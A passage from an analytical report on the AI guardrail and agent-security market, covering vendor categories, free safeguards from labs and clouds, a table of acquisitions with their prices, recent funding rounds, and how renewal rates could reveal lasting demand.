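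The objection applies less to the records themselves, because disputes would continue even if errors disappeared. But keeping logs creates a privacy risk, since years of stored chats contain names, addresses and sometimes news of a death in the family. A shop should keep them until the time limit for claims has passed and then delete them.

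## Who sells safeguards now: guardrail vendors, clouds and labs

Since 2024, larger companies have bought many of the best-known guardrail vendors, while investors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into new ones.

### What vendors sell, and to whom

On 20 November 2026, the directory Agent Security Index (2026) listed 102 tools for securing AI agents:

| Kind of tool | What it does | Number |
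|---|---|---|
| Text filters | Block attacks, data leaks and unsafe output | 17 |
| Tool gateways and scanners | Control which tools an agent can reach, and check those tools for flaws | 17 |
| Runtime security | Finds a company's agents, watches them and enforces policy | 23 |
| Attack testing | Looks for weaknesses before attackers do | 16 |
| Identity and permissions | Gives each agent its own limited, traceable access | 16 |
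| Audit | Records what agents did | 13 |

The customers are mostly organisations with their own security teams. HiddenLayer (2026), a vendor, says it signed more than 50 customers in a year, including banks, insurers, airlines, drug companies and US defence and intelligence bodies. According to SiliconANGLE's *AIR Security launches with $50M to build a firewall for AI agents* (2026), AIR Security, a newer vendor, has more than 20 customers, about a quarter of them large enterprises, and its strongest demand comes from finance and pharmaceuticals. A small online shop is more likely to use the filter that comes with its cloud account.

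Vendors usually negotiate prices privately, but some larger suppliers disclose what they charge for. SentinelOne (2025), a security company that now owns a guardrail vendor, generally charges for each device or server it protects. That suits an employer who wants to monitor how staff use AI. It suits a support chat less well, since the chat may handle a million messages on a handful of servers. Amazon charges for its filter by the amount of text. In December 2024 it cut the price of basic content filtering by 80%, to $0.15 per 1,000 blocks of up to 1,000 characters, so checking a million short messages cost $150. Cloudflare helps all customers find the language models on their sites but sells attack detection only as an extra for enterprise customers.

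Forecasts of the market's size depend heavily on which tools the forecaster counts, since text filters make up only a sixth of those in the directory. In June 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that "guardian agents", AI systems that supervise other AI systems, would account for at least 10 to 15% of the market for AI agents by 2030. This is a poor guide to how much independent vendors will earn, because nobody knows how large the AI agent market will be and the share might include gates that labs build into their own agents.

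### What clouds and labs supply

Labs and clouds offer their own safeguards, many of them free:

| Product | Supplier | What it covers | Works with rival models | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation endpoint | OpenAI | Hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content, violence, illicit advice | Yes | Free |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | Whatever the deployer's written policy describes | Yes | Free to download |
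| Llama Guard and Prompt Guard | Meta | Harmful content, jailbreaks, prompt injection | Yes | Free to download |
| Prompt Shields | Microsoft Azure | Attacks by users, instructions hidden in documents | Yes, except for some agent features | By usage |
| Bedrock Guardrails | Amazon | Harmful content, chosen topics, personal data, attacks, unsupported claims | Yes | By usage |
| Model Armor | Google Cloud | Attacks, data leaks, malicious links, harmful content | Yes | By usage |
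| Permission gate in Claude Code | Anthropic | An agent's actions | No | No extra charge for most subscribers |

All the text filters here can check text from a rival's model. Meta publishes Llama Guard's weights, so a deployer can run it beside any model. Agent Security Index notes that Amazon and Google let customers send in text from models hosted elsewhere. Clouds have a commercial reason to allow this, since they rent out models from several labs. A deployer that uses three labs' models therefore doesn't need an independent vendor to get one filter for all of them.

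Safeguards closer to the model's internals or the agent's actions are harder to use outside the vendor's own products. Anthropic's permission gate and probes work only with its own products. Microsoft is testing a version of Prompt Shields that also scans what an agent's tools return, but it covers only certain tools and only agents on Microsoft's Foundry service.

The free products leave deployers with work to do. OpenAI's moderation endpoint doesn't check for prompt injection, so the shop would need another filter for that. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the shop has to write the policy, host the model and check its mistakes. Free tools can also lose their maintainers. LLM Guard, an open-source filter from the vendor Protect AI, stopped receiving updates in July 2026, a year after the security company Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI.

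### Who has bought the vendors

Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* counted eight purchases of AI security start-ups, worth more than $2 billion in total, in the 18 months to autumn 2025. Published prices for such deals can be far off. Forrester put Check Point's purchase of Lakera at about $300 million, but Check Point (2026) reported paying about $190 million in net cash. That figure excludes any payment in shares and subtracts Lakera's own cash, so the real gap may be smaller.

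The evidence for other prices varies. Paladin Capital Group, an investor in CalypsoAI, confirmed in its announcement *Paladin led the Series A and follow-on financings for CalypsoAI* that F5 agreed to pay $180 million for the company. SentinelOne said only that it would buy Prompt Security with cash and stock, and the figure of about $250 million comes from the Israeli newspaper Calcalist. Palo Alto Networks (2025) reported spending $1,054.4 million in cash on all its acquisitions in the year it bought Protect AI. That total is consistent with Forrester's figure of $650 million for Protect AI but doesn't confirm it.

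The 2026 prices come mainly from two trade publications. *Cybersecurity M&A Targets AI Agents and Browser Security* (Curry, 2026) covers the spring deals by Palo Alto Networks and OpenAI, and SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026) covers May. A dash in the table marks a deal without a reported price.

| Date | Buyer | Company bought | What it mainly sold | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
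| Aug 2024 | Cisco | Robust Intelligence | Model testing | About $500 million (estimate) |
| Jul 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | Model scanning and testing | $650 million (reported) |
| Sep 2025 | SentinelOne | Prompt Security | Monitoring and filtering of AI use | About $250 million (reported) |
| Sep 2025 | CrowdStrike | Pangea | Text filters, data redaction | $260 million (reported) |
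| Sep 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI | Text filters, attack testing | $180 million (confirmed by an investor) |
| Late 2025 | Check Point | Lakera | Text filters, attack testing | About $190 million net cash (confirmed) |
| Feb 2026 | Check Point | Cyata | Discovery and control of agents | Under $65 million (estimate) |
| Feb 2026 | Proofpoint | Acuvity | Monitoring and governance of AI use | – |
| Feb 2026 | Palo Alto Networks | Koi | Control of agents and add-ons on staff devices | $400 million (reported) |
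| Mar 2026 | OpenAI | Promptfoo | Attack testing | Undisclosed |
| Spring 2026 | Palo Alto Networks | Portkey | Gateway between agents, models and tools | – |
| May 2026 | Cisco | Astrix Security | Identity and permissions for agents | About $400 million (estimate) |
| May 2026 | Akamai | LayerX | Control of AI use in browsers | About $205 million (reported) |
| May 2026 | Check Point | Deepchecks | Testing of model output | $10–20 million (reported) |
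| Aug 2026 | Anaconda | Enkrypt AI | Security and compliance checks | – |
| Sep 2026 | Harvey | Guardrails AI | Output checks, simulated users for testing | – |

Check Point paid about $150 million for Cyata and two other companies, including $85 million for one of the other two, according to press reports cited by SecurityWeek. That puts Cyata's price at no more than about $65 million.

Security and networking companies made 13 of these 16 purchases. OpenAI, the only lab on the list, bought a testing tool to merge into Frontier, its platform for building and managing agents. Anaconda, which sells software to developers, bought Enkrypt AI to add security, governance and compliance to its platform, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026).

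Harvey is a deployer that sells AI agents to law firms. Harvey (2026) explains that every firm asks how to know what an agent will do before using it for client work. Guardrails AI had worked on that question for three years, and its open-source toolkit is downloaded more than 250,000 times a month. A deployer whose agents handle sensitive work may prefer to employ the people who can specify and test its rules rather than buy their services.

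Few independent sellers of text filters remain. Of the 17 filters in the directory, six came from companies that have since been sold. Cloud providers, established security and networking companies, Meta and the chipmaker NVIDIA supply another eight. The other three come from two independent start-ups, Lasso Security and NeuralTrust, and an open-source project called Vigil, which has had no new code since January 2024.

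### What the new money pays for

HiddenLayer announced a $100 million funding round on 2 September 2026. It plans to spend the money on software that monitors agents as they run and stops manipulation, misuse of tools and unauthorised actions. One new product is for coding-agent harnesses. HiddenLayer also plans to expand in Europe.

AIR came out of secrecy the day before with $50 million, raised in two rounds within its first six months. Its product checks the add-ons that agents install. These include skills, which are packaged instructions for a particular kind of task, and servers that connect agents to tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. AIR finds a company's agents, checks their add-ons, and keeps checking because whoever maintains a skill can rewrite it after a security team has approved it. If an add-on turns out to be malicious, the team can revoke it everywhere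 at once. The money will pay for researchers and for sales staff in the US and Europe.

To show the need for this, AIR (2026) reports that more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installations, relied on instructions from untrusted outside sources. These figures measure how many agents are exposed, not how many have been attacked, and the company profits if customers worry about this exposure.

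Other vendors with similar products also raised money. Zenity announced $125 million in August for securing agents (Zenity, 2026). Straiker, which finds, tests and monitors agents, raised $64 million in June (Alspach, 2026), and Rein Security raised $25 million in October (Wheatley, 2026). Lasso, one of the two remaining independent filter start-ups, raised $30 million in September, bringing the total for the six companies to $394 million.

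The funding is some evidence that investors don't expect labs and clouds to take the whole market. It is weaker evidence of customer demand, since investors can profit if a larger company buys the start-up before its product has sold well.

### From filtering text to controlling tools

Vendors now describe their products differently. Palo Alto Networks' *Securing the AI Enterprise* (2026) presents the new version of its AI security suite as a move from "model risk to agent behavior". The suite used to scan models for flaws, and now also scans agents' code, skills and tool servers for unsafe permissions and hidden injections.

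The acquisitions suggest the same trend. None of the six companies bought in 2024 and 2025 mainly sold products for controlling agents' tools and permissions, but four of the ten bought in 2026 did: Cyata, Koi, Portkey and Astrix. Koi and Astrix together cost about $800 million. However, if the timing were random, all four would still fall in 2026 about one time in nine, and what some of the companies mainly sold could be classified either way.

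Of the 102 tools in the directory, 56 are gateways, runtime security or identity products, more than three times the number of text filters. But the directory covers agent security tools, so we would expect it to list many products of those three kinds.

The change looks smaller inside individual products. Lakera's filter already read data from tool servers when Check Point announced in 2025 that it was buying the company. The filter now also reads the agent's tool calls and the tools' descriptions, but it is still a detector and doesn't limit the agent's permissions. AIR sells both kinds of protection. It can revoke an add-on, which limits what the agent can do, and it screens incoming material for malicious instructions, which is text filtering.

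Vendors have added controls over tools and permissions to their products, but they also keep releasing new text filters. In September, ZeroDrift launched a service that checks agent-generated messages against company policies (Gillin, 2026). The same week, Lasso introduced a filter that it says takes under five milliseconds per decision on an ordinary processor.

Jonathan Care, an analyst at the research firm KuppingerCole, expects the separate market for filters to disappear. He told Zorz (2026), in *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*, that standalone detection of prompt injection was "on borrowed time" because gateways and the labs' own guardrails would absorb it. He expects a market to survive for products that control what an agent may do, and on whose behalf, while it is working.

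Care bases this on the early market for fraud detection, where he worked as an analyst. Vendors first sold separate tools, such as a way to recognise a customer's device or rules for suspicious payments. Fraud detection became a proper market once buyers wanted a single system that combined these signals and made a decision on each payment as it happened.

The comparison gives a reason to expect combined products, but not to expect independent companies to sell them. Care himself points to Cisco, Check Point and the password company 1Password, which all bought start-ups that manage identity or access for agents. A lab that builds the harness is also well placed to decide what an agent may do, as Anthropic does in Claude Code.

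### What the purchases say about demand

Security companies have spent heavily on guardrail vendors, which suggests they don't expect labs and clouds to make those vendors unnecessary soon. The best evidence that customers want these products comes from SentinelOne's results after it bought Prompt Security. Calcalist's *SentinelOne’s $24.4 million restructuring charge hits profits as AI security ARR triples* reports that SentinelOne's recurring revenue from AI security had tripled by summer 2026, and that Prompt Security was among its fastest-growing parts.

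But revenue from part of a bundle is hard to interpret. Palo Alto Networks says in its annual report that it divides the price of a combined contract in proportion to what each part would cost separately. Suppose a customer pays $90 to protect its computers, and the supplier then adds AI security, which it would sell separately for $30, without raising the price. The supplier would attribute 30/120 of the $90, or $22.50, to AI security, although the customer pays nothing extra for it. SentinelOne may count its recurring revenue differently, but any supplier that sells a bundle has to divide the price somehow.

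Forrester expected the purchases to lead to bundles of this kind, with filters, model scanning and limits on agents included in security products that customers already use. It advised customers to ask whether suppliers would charge separately for these features. For a deployer, this would resemble a lab absorbing the safeguards, except that the security suite covers several labs' models.

The purchases may also have had little to do with customer demand. According to Forrester, acquirers wanted skilled staff and a quick start, and above all didn't want to be the only major security company without an AI product. Check Point could afford to act on that worry because it paid about 7% of its 2025 revenue for Lakera. Sellers also had reasons to sell early, including customers' tight budgets and rules that differed by country. In May 2026 the data security company Cyera bought Genie Security,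 a five-month-old start-up, for an estimated $50 million. Check Point bought only the team and intellectual property of Deepchecks.

These acquisitions look most like consolidation into suites, because security companies made most of them and then added the products to their existing platforms. Prices in the hundreds of millions suggest that the buyers also expected real sales. Few of the buyers were labs, but this doesn't show that labs are leaving the market to others, since a lab can build its own safeguards.

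### Buying from an independent vendor or from the lab

An independent vendor can apply the same rules and keep the same kind of log across every model a deployer uses. The deployer can then switch labs more cheaply because its safeguards stay in place. A vendor also has no reason to hide the weaknesses of a lab's model. The lab earns money when customers use its model, and a filter that blocks many requests reduces that use.

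Cloud providers share some of the first advantage, because their filters also work with several labs' models. Vendors also have conflicts of interest, since they sell more when customers are afraid and publish their own accuracy figures. When Check Point agreed to buy Lakera, CyberScoop's *Check Point acquires AI security firm Lakera* repeated the vendor's claim that it wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of items. The BELLS-O tests later found a far higher rate, although on different data.

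A vendor may also be only partly independent of the labs. HiddenLayer has a leading lab as a customer and Microsoft's venture fund as an investor. These ties don't show that its judgement is biased, but a deployer that wants a neutral check on Microsoft or that lab should ask about them.

The lab can use probes that take little compute, and it sees attacks on all its customers. If attackers find a weakness, the lab can retrain the model as well as the filter. It also doesn't have to make a profit on the filter.

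Because of these advantages, a deployer that needs only a generic filter on a single lab's model will usually do better without a separate vendor. Vendors have a stronger case for permissions and records that cover several labs' agents, and the strongest case when the deployer has to convince an outsider that somebody other than the lab did the checking.

### What renewals would show

Vendors' growth figures don't show whether demand will last. HiddenLayer's recurring revenue grew more than tenfold in a year, and Enterprise Security Tech's *Noma Security Raises $100M to Tackle the Next Frontier of AI Risk* (2025) reports growth of over 1,300% at another vendor. Neither figure comes with a starting amount, and tenfold growth could take a company from $500,000 to $5 million or from $5 million to $50 million. Most of these customers are also new and have yet to decide whether to renew.

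Gross and net revenue retention would be more useful measures of renewal. Gross retention is the share of last year's revenue that a vendor keeps from the same customers, ignoring increases in what they spend. Net retention includes those increases. Suppose 100 customers each pay $100,000. If 30 leave and the other 70 each spend 50% more, revenue rises from $10 million to $10.5 million. Net retention is a healthy 105%, but gross retention is only 70%, which would suggest that many customers tried the product and found they could do without it.

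The results would have to cover filters and control of agents separately, and also separate out customers whose cloud already includes a filter.

| Explanation of the purchases | What renewals would look like |
|---|---|
| Lasting demand for independent safeguards | Customers with a free filter from their cloud still renew a separately priced product, without large discounts |
| Consolidation into suites | Customers renew the suite, but few pay extra for AI security |
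| Early exits from a weak market | Customers drop the product, and the buyer closes it or writes down its value |

A single start-up has too few customers to measure its renewal rate precisely. If 45 of HiddenLayer's 50 or so new customers renewed, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 78% to 97%. The large security companies have enough customers, but SentinelOne's contracts typically last one to three years and Palo Alto's one to five. Some customers who signed up soon after the 2025 acquisitions therefore won't have to decide whether to renew until 2028 or later.
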